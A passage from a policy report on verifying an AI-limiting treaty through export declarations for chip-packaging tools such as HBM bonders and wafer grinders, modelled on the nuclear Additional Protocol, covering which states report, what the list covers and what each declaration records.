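| + Singapore | At least 95.5% | Hybrid bonders from ASMPT |
| + Netherlands | No change | Die-to-wafer hybrid bonders from Besi |
| + Austria and Germany | No change | Hybrid bonders from EV Group and SUSS |
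| + United States | No change | Surface preparation for hybrid bonding |

The shares are minimums because the remaining 4.5 per cent includes Hanwha and Kulicke & Soffa. Three states account for nearly all the bonders that memory makers use today. The Netherlands, Austria and Germany will become more important as memory makers move to hybrid bonding, and they might join as a group, since EU members share one list of controlled dual-use goods. The United States supplies few additional tools, but a treaty limiting AI is unlikely to exist without it.

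There would be little point in starting the scheme without South Korea, because the other supplier states could report on less than 16 per cent of revenue from the bonders now used for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Without Japan, the scheme would miss most thinning tools but few bonders.

Singapore's absence would matter even though ASMPT had only 5.6 per cent of the bonder market, because someone equipping a secret packaging plant needs only a few machines and will look for a supplier whose government does not report. ASMPT's share was worth about 19 million dollars in nine months, or about ten bonders at an assumed price of two million dollars each. That is too many to leave unreported under a treaty concerned with hidden clusters of a few thousand chips.

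Two things would partly compensate for a missing supplier. A plant that stacks memory needs thinning tools as well as bonders, so a buyer who obtained bonders from a state outside the scheme might still appear in Japan's reports as a buyer of thinning tools. But makers of many ordinary chips also buy thinning tools, so one more sale would not stand out. The scheme could also extend the uranium rule to packaging tools, so that importers report without being asked. This would reveal an absent supplier's sales to honest members, but a government helping to hide the plant would leave the machine out of its report.

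China makes these tools too. The MATCH Act names 15 companies, nearly all of them based in China, for comprehensive controls. They include Piotech, which makes hybrid bonders, and Hwatsing, which makes thinning tools. Chinese makers of packaging tools sell mainly to their home market, so it would matter little for now if China did not join as an exporter. It would matter more if China did not join as an importer, because nobody could ask Beijing to confirm that a reported machine had arrived where the seller said it was going.

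### Reporting when the aim is denial

In the nuclear system, a state can usually qualify to buy reactor parts. The main condition is that it puts all its nuclear material under safeguards, and in return Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises it access to peaceful nuclear technology. China has no comparable way to qualify under chip controls. The MATCH Act's "countrywide controls" require a licence and set a policy of refusing it, so a Chinese company could not obtain one by opening its plant to inspectors.

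These controls are closer to those of CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc between 1949 and 1994. A treaty to limit AI would probably need China as a party, and the draft by Scher and colleagues would give it one of the first seats on the Executive Council. Beijing objects to the present controls, and in July it denounced the plan to add three export-control measures to the defence bill (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

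Denying exports would also make export declarations less informative. When a government refuses to let a toolmaker sell to a Chinese memory company, it has a record of the refusal. If the company then buys a Chinese machine, the machine never crosses a border and nobody declares it. Refusals give Chinese toolmakers more customers, but lifting the controls would not stop China from building up its own toolmakers, because it has other reasons to do so.

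China would have another reason for suspicion. South Korean and Dutch declarations would show which Chinese plants were buying bonders and how many, and US officials could use that information to decide which plants to cut off next.

There is some precedent for cooperating with a country on export rules while denying it technology. In 1975, the Soviet Union met with the United States in London to set rules for nuclear exports while CoCom was still blocking sales of Western computers to it. The parallel is limited because the London rules restricted third countries and the Soviet Union took part as a supplier, whereas under a packaging scheme other states would be reporting on China's own purchases.

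The scheme would therefore have to treat all buyers alike. South Korea would report a bonder sold to Micron in the United States in the same way as one sold to CXMT, and China would report its own exports. The declarations would go only to the verification body, whose staff would include Chinese nationals, and supplier governments would have no right to see one another's reports. However, a government always knows what its own companies have sold, and no treaty could reliably stop it from sharing this with an ally. Washington probably knows a good deal about these sales already, so China might lose little additional secrecy, though Beijing may not agree.

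### The charge of a cartel

Many developing countries have long seen the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a cartel, in which a few industrial states decide who may buy technology that everyone may use under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A group for packaging tools would be more open to that charge, because it would have fewer members and one South Korean company holds most of the market for the main product. If governments pooled their sales figures, the data could help toolmakers learn their rivals' prices and customers. Buyers would also have reason to fear that a group set up to report sales would soon start to restrict those sales.

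A state can report an export and still allow it, as it can under the Additional Protocol. The European objections to the MATCH Act leave room for such reporting. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and the Dutch cabinet insists on deciding for itself what Dutch companies sell to China. A duty to report would leave that decision with the Dutch government and cost Besi no sales. The Netherlands already accepts the same duty for exports of nuclear equipment.

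The reply is strong as far as the rules go, but reporting can still affect trade. A report could lead inspectors to a buyer's plant, and some buyers will prefer a supplier whose sales stay private. To report every bonder, a government needs a law that makes companies disclose their sales, and it could later turn that law into a licensing system. The resistance on the IAEA's Board in 1992 suggests that governments can find disclosure hard to accept even when it restricts nothing. Keeping reporting and export control in separate institutions, as the nuclear system does, would at least let a state join the reporting scheme without joining a suppliers' group.

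### A voluntary start

A few supplier states could begin without a treaty, as states did with nuclear exports in 1993. The most lasting product of that voluntary scheme was its list of items to report, which became Annex II of the Additional Protocol. Starting early would also preserve information about where packaging tools went, which would be hard to recover later. If each machine costs two million dollars, as assumed here, toolmakers sell more than 200 thermocompression bonders for HBM each year. Most will still be running when a treaty comes into force, and no government or international body keeps a common record of where they went.

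The participating states would have to start reporting at the same time. If South Korea reported and Singapore did not, Hanmi could complain that customers who valued secrecy would go to ASMPT. If South Korea, Singapore and Japan all took part, buyers of thermocompression bonders would have few other suppliers. The Netherlands would be the next country to recruit, before hybrid bonding spreads to memory production.

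It is harder to say who would receive the reports. In 1993 the IAEA already had inspectors who could use reports on nuclear exports, but AI has no verification body. If the four governments pooled their data or gave it to the US government, China would have good reason to say the scheme was meant to deny it technology, and that could make a later treaty harder to negotiate.

A more modest version would avoid this. Each government could require its toolmakers to record every sale in an agreed format. It would keep the records within the country and promise to give them to a future verification body. Nobody could check in the meantime whether the records were complete, and a government might later break its promise, so the arrangement would only prepare for verification. But it would cost little and leave sales and licensing decisions alone. China could keep the same records from the beginning,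 at little cost while its toolmakers still sell mainly at home.

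## Deciding which bonders and thinning tools go on the list

Supplier states must first agree on which machines to record, whether they report to a verification body or only keep records at home. This was the easy part for the nuclear negotiators, since almost everything in Annex II of the Additional Protocol has only one purpose. Because packaging tools have many uses, a treaty could copy the Protocol's reporting procedure but would need another way of choosing items.

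### Why the nuclear list can be short

Annex II covers equipment for six kinds of nuclear plant and reactor materials such as heavy water and graphite. Its definitions fill 42 pages of the IAEA's text, but few shipments meet them, because an item must be especially designed or prepared for nuclear use. A centrifuge rotor tube is a thin-walled cylinder built to spin at very high speed, and an engineer can recognise one from its material and dimensions. Annex II therefore lists the tube but leaves out the dual-use filament-winding machine that made it.

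Annex II also omits technology and software, which the Trigger List now includes. A company that emails centrifuge drawings abroad may need a licence, but its government does not report the transfer to the IAEA under Annex II.

In this comparison, an HBM stack corresponds to the rotor tube and a bonder to the filament-winding machine. A literal translation of Annex II would list memory stacks and accelerators but none of the packaging tools. The protocol covers manufacturing separately in Annex I, which lists 15 activities that a state must declare wherever they take place on its territory. Making rotor tubes is one of them, and stacking HBM could be a similar entry in an AI treaty. But a government that is hiding a plant will not declare it. Reports from the sellers of the machines would help, but to get them a treaty would have to list manufacturing equipment, which Annex II does not.

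### Whether any packaging tool passes the test

The table compares five kinds of tool. Toolmakers seldom publish unit sales, so only the figure for thermocompression bonders is based on revenue data, along with the $2 million price assumed earlier. "Probably" marks a guess based on how widely manufacturers use the tool.

| Tool | Uses outside AI | Rough numbers | Features an entry could measure |
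|---|---|---|---|
| Thermocompression bonder | Graphics, networking and other processors | More than 200 sold a year for HBM | Placement accuracy, heated bonding head, die thickness |
| Hybrid bonder, die to wafer | Desktop and server processors | No public total; about 50 in Samsung's planned line | Placement accuracy, connection spacing |
| Hybrid bonder, wafer to wafer | Camera sensors, flash storage | Probably hundreds in service | Alignment accuracy, wafer diameter |
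| Temporary bonding equipment | Power chips, radio chips, sensors | Probably hundreds in service | Wafer diameter, use of a rigid carrier |
| Grinder or polisher | Most packaged chips | Probably thousands in service | Final wafer thickness, wafer diameter |

Thermocompression bonders sold for HBM come closest to passing. Every major maker of AI chips uses HBM, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), and three companies produce 97 per cent of it. But the first product to contain HBM, in 2015, was a graphics processor sold mainly for video games. The same type of machine can also attach non-memory chips. C2MI's *Panasonic FCB3*, an equipment page from a Canadian packaging laboratory, describes a general-purpose machine that places chips to within 3 micrometres, can place them on a wafer, and can be fitted with a thermocompression head.

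Whether a placement accuracy of 3 micrometres is good enough depends on the spacing of the connections. Suppose the metal bumps are 20 micrometres wide and 40 apart. A die that lands 3 micrometres off still overlaps 85 per cent of each bump's width, and the joint will probably work. The copper pads in hybrid bonding are much smaller. If they are 2.5 micrometres wide and 5 apart, the same error makes each pad completely miss the one it is meant to join. Placement accuracy therefore separates hybrid bonders from other machines quite well, but it is much less useful for distinguishing a bonder sold for HBM from a laboratory's general-purpose machine, which might be able to stack memory slowly.

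A hybrid bonder's accuracy does not show that its owner makes AI chips. AMD uses hybrid bonding to add extra memory to desktop processors for gamers, while Chiang reports in *HBM hybrid bonding race heats up, but memory makers slow to adopt* that memory makers have been slow to use the method for HBM. In China, the tool may matter sooner for logic chips than for HBM. Analysts cited in *Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding* (Hsiao, 2026) see denser stacking as one of the few ways left for Chinese firms to narrow the performance gap, because US controls limit their access to the tools for making smaller transistors. A list entry written only for memory stacking would miss bonders used for logic chips.

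Wafer-to-wafer bonders clearly fail the test, because manufacturers use them for camera sensors and for 3D NAND, the flash memory in phones and solid-state drives. Governments may still connect the technique with AI. Downing (2026), in *China's draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix's reported patent licensing*, describes a Chinese proposal to require licenses for exports of 3D NAND bonding technology. The draft classifies the technology under AI chip design and also covers DRAM, but it does not cover finished chips or drives. By contrast, Annex II covers hardware and omits know-how.

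Grinders are the hardest tools to connect with AI. Plants thin most chips before packaging them, and wafer thickness does not set HBM apart, because flash memory makers also stack very thin dies and some power chips work better when thin. Temporary bonding equipment is a slightly better indicator of what its owner makes. Ordinary wafers usually go through the grinder on adhesive tape, while memory wafers with through-silicon vias need to be temporarily bonded to a rigid carrier. Some power chips and sensors need this too, but a buyer of both a grinder and a temporary bonder is more likely to be stacking chips than a buyer of a grinder alone.

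None of the five meets the test used for nuclear equipment as written. A treaty could reword the test as "especially designed for stacking HBM", and many thermocompression bonders would then qualify. But while a rotor tube's design is visible in the tube itself, an HBM bonder may differ from other bonders only in its settings, its accessories or the seller's brochure. A toolmaker could therefore avoid reporting by selling the same machine as a general chip placer.

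### Distinguishability

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, offer a way to rank such tools. They argue that arms control depends partly on how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones (distinguishability) and on how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the civilian economy (integration). If the uses look alike, inspectors need close access to tell them apart. If the technology is widespread, close access exposes many secrets unrelated to the agreement. They expect cooperation to be hardest where both problems occur.

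When the distinction is between AI and other uses, rather than military and other uses, grinders fare worst because they look the same whatever they thin and are used throughout the chip industry. Thermocompression bonders for HBM fare better on both counts because there are fewer of them and a handful of companies buy most of them.

A machine's use is also easier to identify once it is installed. It is hard to tell what a bonder in a shipping crate will be used for, but an inspector can see whether one on a production line is stacking memory dies with copper vias. The list therefore only has to include machines whose locations would be worth checking, even if their use can't be established in advance. Even a perfect test for AI use would not identify violations, because the legality of a bonder that makes AI memory, like that of a reactor part, depends on whether it is in a monitored plant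 or a hidden one.

### What existing controls cover

In 1993 the IAEA's Board could adopt a ready-made list from the nuclear suppliers. The obvious place to look for a similar list is the rule that the US Bureau of Industry and Security published in December 2024. It restricted HBM and added controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment, by the count in Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024).

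*Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the think tank CSIS, says that the new entries include equipment for HBM and advanced packaging. However, the new entries for stacking equipment cover only etching tools, not bonders or grinders. Entry 3B001.c.4 covers machines that etch the holes for through-silicon vias, provided they cut more than 7 micrometres of silicon a minute, make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, and keep variation in depth across the wafer to no more than 2 per cent. Entry 3B001.c.3 covers machines that etch the back of the thinned wafer to expose the vias.

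Grinding takes place between these two steps. 3B001.c.3 requires, among other things, that the machine can correct for uneven thickness left by grinding, so the drafters knew about the grinding step when they left the grinder out. The rule also covers some software for designing multi-chip packages but adds no entry for the bonders that assemble them. AI Frontiers identifies the lack of controls on hybrid bonding as a gap and suggests restricting hybrid bonders, along with tools that measure alignment between layers and tools that separate dies with plasma.

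Bonders and thinning tools do appear in an older part of the US list, entry 3B991. The 2024 rule changed its heading but not its descriptions of these tools:

- Die bonders qualify if they are specially designed for "hybrid integrated circuits", can move more than 37.5 millimetres in each direction, and place dies with an error finer than 10 micrometres. The term is an old one for circuits that combine separate components on one base, and has nothing to do with hybrid bonding.
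- Another entry covers machines that make several bonds in a single operation. Its examples are old techniques such as tape bonding. A thermocompression bonder joins thousands of bumps at once, so it might qualify on a literal reading.
- A third covers equipment specially designed to process the backs of wafers thinner than 100 micrometres and then separate them. A note exempts machines that lap and polish a single side, which makes its reach over grinders uncertain.

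These three descriptions carry only anti-terrorism controls, which by themselves do not require a licence for China. The 2024 rule extended US licensing to many foreign-made tools, including these, when a company with a "Footnote 5" mark on the US blacklist takes part in the deal. The same bonder could therefore need a US licence for one Chinese buyer but not for another. Morgan Lewis counts 16 entries that received the mark in 2024.

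The old accuracy threshold also shows how a numerical limit can separate similar machines. C2MI's *Datacon EVO 2200* describes a general die bonder with an error of 10 micrometres. The US entry covers only machines with a smaller error, so this one falls just outside it. The Panasonic machine easily meets the accuracy condition but may not meet the others.

Later US proposals have not filled the gap. The summary of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers remote use of chips, exports to countries with a high risk of diversion, and checks by chip packagers on their customers, but not packaging tools. TrendForce also points out that the United States and its allies apply different equipment lists. Supplier states could borrow wording from these controls, but they would have to write most of the list themselves.

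### Narrow and broad lists

The narrowest useful list would cover only thermocompression bonders sold for HBM. It would produce a little over 200 machine records a year, which a small office could check one by one. But it would leave out Samsung's planned line of about 50 hybrid bonders, as well as any general chip placer with a heated head, even one bought to stack memory.

At the other extreme, a treaty could require reports on exports of all chipmaking equipment. TrendForce cites an industry forecast of 6.55 trillion yen for sales of Japanese-made equipment in fiscal 2026. At an assumed 300 million yen (about two million dollars) per machine, that would be nearly 22,000 machines from Japan alone. The number of exports would be lower, because some machines stay in Japan and many cost more. At five times the assumed price, the total would still be more than 4,000 machines, including those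 sold in Japan.

A database can easily hold 22,000 records, but officials would have to follow up those that do not agree. If this happened for 1 per cent of the machines, they would have about 220 cases a year from Japan alone, compared with two or three under the narrow list. Most would concern late deliveries or wrong addresses at plants that make ordinary chips, and investigating them would make officials slower to notice a serious case. Companies would also be disclosing a large amount of trade unrelated to AI, which would give their governments a good argument for not joining.

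US export rules handle the same trade-off by dividing tools into two groups. For tools used only for advanced chips, the Bureau restricts exports to all of China. For tools that are also legitimately used to make older chips, its controls depend on the buyer and the intended use. These buyer and use controls leave much ordinary trade alone but rely on the seller knowing the real buyer and use. Industry sources told CSIS that Chinese firms had deceived exporters by using shell companies and partner firms to get US equipment. A treaty that required reports only when the buyer said it was making HBM would have the same weakness, since the operator of a hidden plant would claim a different use.

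Governments could instead report each export of the machines that best indicate AI chip packaging, and report common machines only as yearly totals for each buyer, whatever the buyer said it planned to make. The Additional Protocol already takes a similar approach with its yearly reports on raw uranium. Yearly totals would arrive too late to warn of a new plant, but they could help confirm a suspicion raised by a reported bonder export.

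### An illustrative list

The following list applies this approach. It is only an illustration, and engineers from the toolmaking companies would need to test the numbers.

| Entry | Threshold | Reporting | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Thermocompression bonders | Heated head; placement error of 3 micrometres or less; handles dies thinner than 100 micrometres | Each machine | They stack most HBM today and can mount it beside processors |
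| 2. Die-to-wafer hybrid bonders | Placement error of 0.5 micrometres or less | Each machine | They can stack logic now and may stack later generations of HBM |
| 3. Wafer-to-wafer hybrid bonders | 300-millimetre wafers; alignment error of 0.5 micrometres or less | Yearly total for each buyer | Their main uses are sensors and flash, but they could also stack DRAM |
| 4. Temporary bonding equipment | 300-millimetre wafers on rigid carriers | Yearly total for each buyer | It says more about stacking than a grinder does |
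| 5. Grinders and polishers | 300-millimetre wafers; final thickness below 100 micrometres | Yearly total for each buyer | Every memory stack needs them, but so do many ordinary chips |
| 6. Critical modules | Bonding heads and alignment units for entries 1 and 2; upgrades that bring a machine within them | Each module, except replacements for parts of a reported machine | A buyer could otherwise assemble a listed machine from unlisted parts |

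The thickness limit of 100 micrometres is based on the height of the finished stack. Eight memory dies and a base die under the HBM4 limit of 775 micrometres average about 86 micrometres each, including the joints. A limit of 50 micrometres would fit the newest sixteen-die stacks but could leave out machines that make eight-die stacks, the type in Nvidia's H100. The list should cover those machines because a hidden cluster of older chips could still break a treaty. The 100-micrometre limit also matches the old US entry, which officials and exporters already know.

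Thickness would be a poor test by itself, because the Datacon machine handles dies as thin as 50 micrometres but has a placement error more than three times the limit in entry 1. Requiring both features keeps it off the list. The Panasonic machine would probably be on the list if it had the heated head and could handle thin dies. That would mean reporting some laboratory equipment, but each machine would take only one line, and this seems better than leaving a gap for anyone willing to stack memory slowly.

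The optional head is also the best reason for listing modules. If modules weren't listed, a company could buy the placer from one supplier and the head from another, and neither purchase would count as buying a bonder. There are precedents for considering components as well as whole machines. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), a revised text of the MATCH Act, directs agencies to consider components such as optics, lasers and electrostatic chucks, which hold a wafer in place. The 2024 US rule lists products that raise the hourly output of certain lithography machines by more than 1 per cent. A treaty should be less strict about spare parts, because maintaining reported bonders could otherwise produce more records than selling new ones.

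The list should also account for software, which Annex II omits. The Bureau of Industry and Security notes that a licence key can switch on a dormant function and move a product from uncontrolled to controlled. A toolmaker could ship a bonder limited to an error of 4 micrometres and later send a key that reduces the error to 2. Governments could cover such tools by applying the threshold to the best performance the hardware can reach with any software its maker supplies. The list would still leave out process recipes, drawings and other know-how. These matter to anyone building bonders, but they can be sent by email and can't be counted like machines.

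### How lists become outdated

Goodman and Stern recount that in 1996 most negotiators of the Additional Protocol agreed that its lists, including Annex II, would need updating, but some wanted the Board to decide alone and others wanted approval from every party or from the IAEA's full membership. Belgium proposed the compromise that became Article 16.b. The Board may amend either annex on the advice of a working group of experts, which any member state can join, and the change takes effect four months later without any government having to ratify it.

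By 2023, 26 years after the Board approved the protocol, nobody had formally proposed using this procedure. The delay has made a revision harder, because it would now have to absorb decades of changes to the Trigger List at once. Both the working group and the Board would be expected to act by consensus. *States' reporting of Annex II exports (AP)* (2015) leaves an update to member states to take up if they decide it is a priority. They have had little reason to hurry, since they can keep their export licensing current by revising the Trigger List without the IAEA, and only the reports fall out of date.

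Annex II reflects an earlier edition of the Trigger List, but accounts differ on which one. Goodman and Stern date it to April 1994, while others give 1995. The difference may come from the specification for nuclear-grade graphite. The Board updated the voluntary scheme's list to the 1994 text, then changed the graphite specification in March 1996 to follow the next revision. A list can combine material from two editions, so an AI treaty should record the source and date of each entry.

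A fixed list of packaging tools would become obsolete much sooner. SK hynix produced the first HBM chip in 2013, so a list written in 1997 could not have mentioned it. If the treaty named only thermocompression bonders, reports would decline as manufacturers moved to hybrid bonding, and the verification body might mistake this for a fall in capacity.

Better drafting can delay the problem. In 2024 the Bureau removed a vacuum requirement from some entries because it wanted to define machines by performance, and transfer-chamber pressure varied between designs. It also replaced its definition of advanced DRAM, which had relied on the size of circuit features. Under the old definition, manufacturers could increase memory density through more compact cells or stacking without crossing the threshold. A packaging list could similarly include any machine that joins chips with connections no more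 than 10 micrometres apart, whatever its makers call the process. That would cover a successor to hybrid bonding before anyone had written an entry for it.

The treaty would still need a procedure for changing the list, with deadlines that do not depend on a government deciding to raise the subject. One possible rule would work as follows:

1. A technical group drawn from all parties reviews the list every year. It publishes its reasons for rejecting any tool that a party has proposed.
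2. An addition takes effect four months after the group recommends it, unless a party objects within the first 90 days. If one does, the parties decide by a two-thirds vote.
3. Once the addition takes effect, exporting states also report sales made since the date of the proposal.
4. An old entry stays until the group finds that its machines can no longer contribute to chips the treaty limits.

The yearly review and the duty to explain omissions follow the revised MATCH Act, which would impose both on US agencies. The default in the second step resembles a rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a recommended change to certain annexes passes if no party objects within 90 days. Some governments would dislike being outvoted, and a supplier state might fear that its rivals would use the list to burden its companies. Governments would accept the rule more easily for a list that only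 requires reports than for one that blocks sales.

Back-reporting is included because buyers act on advance notice. Huawei and other Chinese companies reportedly stockpiled seven million Samsung HBM chips in the month before the US restrictions took effect, according to AI Frontiers. A buyer hiding a plant would have a similar reason to order bonders before reporting began. Back-reporting would record those orders if the treaty also required toolmakers to keep sales records for machines not yet on the list.

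The fourth step departs from export-control practice. Governments often drop controls once the buyer can get a comparable machine elsewhere, because refusing the sale then achieves little. IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* judges that China has already matched foreign capabilities in simpler work such as packaging and testing. For a reporting scheme, this is a reason to keep the entries, because a Chinese bonder sold abroad could equip a hidden plant just as well as a Korean one. Memory makers may also sell their old thermocompression machines when they move to hybrid bonding, so the entry would need to be in place to cover those sales.

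## What each declaration would say and which state would file it

When a machine that meets an entry on the list is exported, a government has to send the verification body a record of the export. That record could build on the table that states already file under the Additional Protocol. The IAEA asks states to number their declarations and each row within them, so the state's name and the two numbers uniquely identify a row. A later declaration can cite that row, even if a different state files it.

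Such references would be especially useful for bonders, which can pass through several owners. Each machine should therefore have its own row, even in an order for 50 hybrid bonders, so that a state reporting a resale years later can cite that row.

### A sample declaration

In this fictitious example, the IAEA's invented state of Ruritania reports exporting one thermocompression bonder to Exportania. The middle column shows whether a nuclear export declaration has the same field.

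| Field | In the nuclear form? | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Yes | Ruritania, declaration 14, row 3 |
| List entry | Yes | 1 (thermocompression bonders) |
| Maker and place of assembly | Maker only | Strelsau Bonding Systems; assembled in Strelsau, Ruritania |
| Model | Only as an optional detail | TB-400 |
| Serial numbers | Yes, where useful | Machine 0217; bonding heads H-1181 and H-1182 |
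| Configuration | Partly (capacity and throughput) | Two heated heads; placement error 1.5 micrometres; dies down to 30 micrometres; 1,200 dies an hour |
| Quantity | Yes | 1 |
| Buyer | No | Meridian Equipment Leasing, Exportania |
| End user | Yes | Northgate Memory, Exportania |
| Location of intended use | Organisation and address | Building 4, 18 Harbour Road, Northgate, with coordinates |
| Connected buildings | No | Building 5, by an overhead wafer track |
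| Type of transfer | No | New machine, five-year lease |
| Export date | Yes | 12 February 2031 |
| Expected installation | No | 20 March 2031 |

The buyer and the end user need separate fields because a leasing company or trading house often stands between the toolmaker and the plant. The procurement channel of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, through which states sought permission to sell Iran nuclear and dual-use goods, is a precedent. According to *Information on the Procurement Channel* (2017), from the Joint Commission's Procurement Working Group, a state had to name the exporter, the importer and any separate end user. It also had to list agents, brokers and freight handlers on another sheet and explain what each did.

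The configuration shows why the machine is on the list. Like the list, it should be based on the best performance the hardware can reach. The hourly rate would help the verification body estimate how much memory the machine could stack. The form omits the price because it would add little and would reveal a good deal to competitors.

A serial number lets an inspector check that the machine in the plant is the one declared, but a label is easy to copy. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men smuggled servers to China and deceived inspectors with non-working replicas that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that equipment works and to look for tampering. The sample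 declaration also gives the serial numbers of the bonding heads, so a forger would have to fake several matching parts.

### Why the location field is weak

The "location of intended use" is where the buyer plans to use the machine. The exporting government usually knows only what the buyer told the seller, and the plan may change after the machine arrives. The IAEA is stricter about locations that a state declares on its own territory. For certain nuclear material and research, it wants an address exact enough to announce an inspection visit, with map coordinates if the address is ambiguous. For exports, it accepts the user's name and address.

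This matters less for some nuclear equipment. Control rods fit a particular type of reactor, so an importer has few places to use them. But a bonder can work in any suitable clean room, and its owner can move or sell it.

A machine can even serve another plant without moving. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes two neighbouring fabs of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. A bridge with an automated overhead track carries wafers between them, so in practice they are one fab. US export rules treated them as separate. One was on the US blacklist because it worked on advanced chips, while the other could import many of the same tools to make older chips.

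A tool in the second building could stay where its exporter said it would be and still process wafers from the first, so an inspector who checked only its location would find nothing wrong. Patel and colleagues infer from the layout that the fabs share equipment. The bridge makes sharing easy, but it does not prove that any particular tool has processed the other fab's wafers.

Patel and colleagues also note that a buyer can have a tool delivered to a warehouse and later move it into any fab. In another case, a company that was free to import most tools was building a clean room across the street from a blacklisted maker of advanced chips. They conclude that exporters should assume they cannot control how a tool is used once it reaches China. That conclusion concerns export controls, under which the supplier's government has little access to the buyer's plants. Under a treaty with inspections,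 inspectors could begin their search from even an imperfect address.

Three additions would make the field more useful. The exporting state would name the exact building and any buildings connected to it, and inspectors would treat a connected group as one location. The importing state would report where the plant actually installed the machine, say within 30 days, and then any later move, including one between buildings on the same site. The IAEA's format already allows such updates, because a state that changes an entry refiles the whole row with a reference to the old one.

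### Where toolmakers build their machines

The Additional Protocol requires a state to report each export "out of" its territory. For packaging tools, that state may not be the one where the toolmaker has its headquarters. Besi's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists its headquarters in Duiven, the Netherlands, but the company has eight development and production facilities across Europe and Asia, and about two-thirds of its staff work in Asia. TechNode Global reports that Besi set up production in Vietnam in 2024, expanded it in 2025 and planned to start building a new plant there in 2026. Besi is moving production and suppliers to Asia as its customers shift from China to South-East Asia.

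Besi also operates in Malaysia. If it shipped a hybrid bonder from there to South Korea, then under the Protocol's wording Malaysia would report the export and the Netherlands would have nothing to declare. A scheme limited to the states where toolmakers have their headquarters would not capture this export.

Where a tool is made has already affected whether it can be exported. In October 2024, according to Patel and colleagues, the US toolmaker Lam Research could not ship a certain etching chamber to China from its American factories. It could legally sell the same chamber from its Malaysian factory to an advanced Chinese fab, as long as no US persons took part in making, selling, installing or servicing it.

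### Which state should report

A treaty could give the duty to file to the state the machine ships from. That state has customs records and can inspect the crate, and the rule would also cover machines sold by traders unconnected to the toolmaker. But every state with an assembly plant would have to join. A company could also move final assembly to a state outside the treaty, either to avoid reporting or, like Besi, to be closer to its customers.

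The duty could instead fall on the state where the toolmaker has its headquarters. ASMPT's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists its corporate headquarters in Singapore, so Singapore would report ASMPT's sales no matter where the company built the machines. Few states would have to report, and each government could take the information from a single company's order book. The treaty would have to define "headquarters", because a company can be incorporated in one state and run from another. A takeover could also move the duty to a different government. The rule would not cover sales by independent dealers.

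The headquarters rule could also cover sales of machines that never cross a border. If a Dutch company assembled a bonder in China for a Chinese customer, there would be no export to report. The Netherlands could still report the sale, provided the treaty referred to machines a company "supplies", not only those it exports.

Requiring reports from both states would close most of these gaps. The Iran deal used similarly broad wording in the annex reproduced in *Joint Commission*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), which covers transfers from a state's territory or by its nationals, whether or not the goods originated there. For the Malaysian shipment, Malaysia would file the full declaration, and the Netherlands would file a shorter one with the serial number, end user and destination. If Malaysia were outside the treaty, the Netherlands would have to file the full declaration.

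The extra paperwork would be modest. For thermocompression bonders, a second report would add about 200 rows a year, and serial numbers would prevent double counting. But the two reports would not be fully independent, because both governments would get much of their information from the same company. If a buyer deceived Besi about the end user, the Dutch and Malaysian reports would probably contain the same mistake. Double reporting mainly protects against missing reports and states that stay out of the treaty.

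### Resale, leases and loans

Machines also change hands after the first sale. In their study of AI chips, Avellar and Grunewald count re-exports and transfers within a country as exports. A treaty on packaging tools should do the same, because one Chinese company can sell a bonder to another, and the bonder can end up in a hidden plant without leaving China. The table shows which state would file the full record if both had to report. The headquarters state would add its shorter report whenever the toolmaker or one of its subsidiaries supplied the item.

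| Case | State that files the full record | What the record adds |
|---|---|---|
| Shipment passing through a third country | The state the machine first left | Route and final destination |
| Re-export by a distributor | The state the machine leaves this time | Reference to the earlier declaration |
| Used machine sold abroad | The state the machine leaves | Reference, age and any upgrades |
| Sale or move within one state | The state where the machine stands | New owner, end user and building |
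| Lease to a plant abroad | The state the machine leaves | Owner, end user and end of lease |
| Demonstration machine | The state the machine leaves | Planned return date |
| Module shipped separately | The state the module leaves | Serial number of the machine it is for |

The duty has to pass from state to state because a toolmaker soon loses track of what its customers do. Avellar and Grunewald write that under US rules Nvidia is not responsible for chips that a distributor resells, unless Nvidia knows the distributor intends to divert them. US law also applies to foreign resellers, but they think tracing chips through foreign companies' records may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments. A treaty could provide that cooperation by making each member responsible for the listed machines on its territory.

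This would not work for a machine sold to a state outside the treaty, since that state would have no duty to report a resale. The toolmaker might still learn of the resale when the new owner asked for parts or repairs. The toolmaker's home government could require it to pass on the machine's new location, and the government could then report the change. An owner could avoid this by using an independent repair company, though the most advanced machines may be hard to maintain without the maker's help.

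Leased and demonstration machines need to be reported because a bonder can stack memory no matter who owns it. A customer may test a machine for months and then buy it, and nothing crosses a border when the purchase happens. The state that shipped a demonstration machine should therefore report it at once and give a return date. If the customer keeps the machine, the state where it is located would report the new owner.

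The Iran channel made no general exception for temporary exports. A machine sent to an exhibition went through the usual review and needed the same certificate from an Iranian authority, although the Procurement Working Group promised to try to speed up such cases. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel* counts ten proposals in the first five months of 2017, two of them for demonstration and display at an exhibition.

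Machines shipped as separate modules are harder to report correctly. Suppose a company sends a bonder's frame from Malaysia and its bonding heads from Austria for its engineers to assemble at the customer's plant, so neither shipment is a complete bonder. The treaty could treat the frame as the machine. Malaysia would then file the main record, and Austria would report the heads and cite the frame's serial number. The headquarters state would be best placed to confirm that the parts belong together because it would have access to the whole order. If different companies supplied the frame and the heads, the verification body would have to match the reports itself.

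### Approval before shipment: the Iran channel

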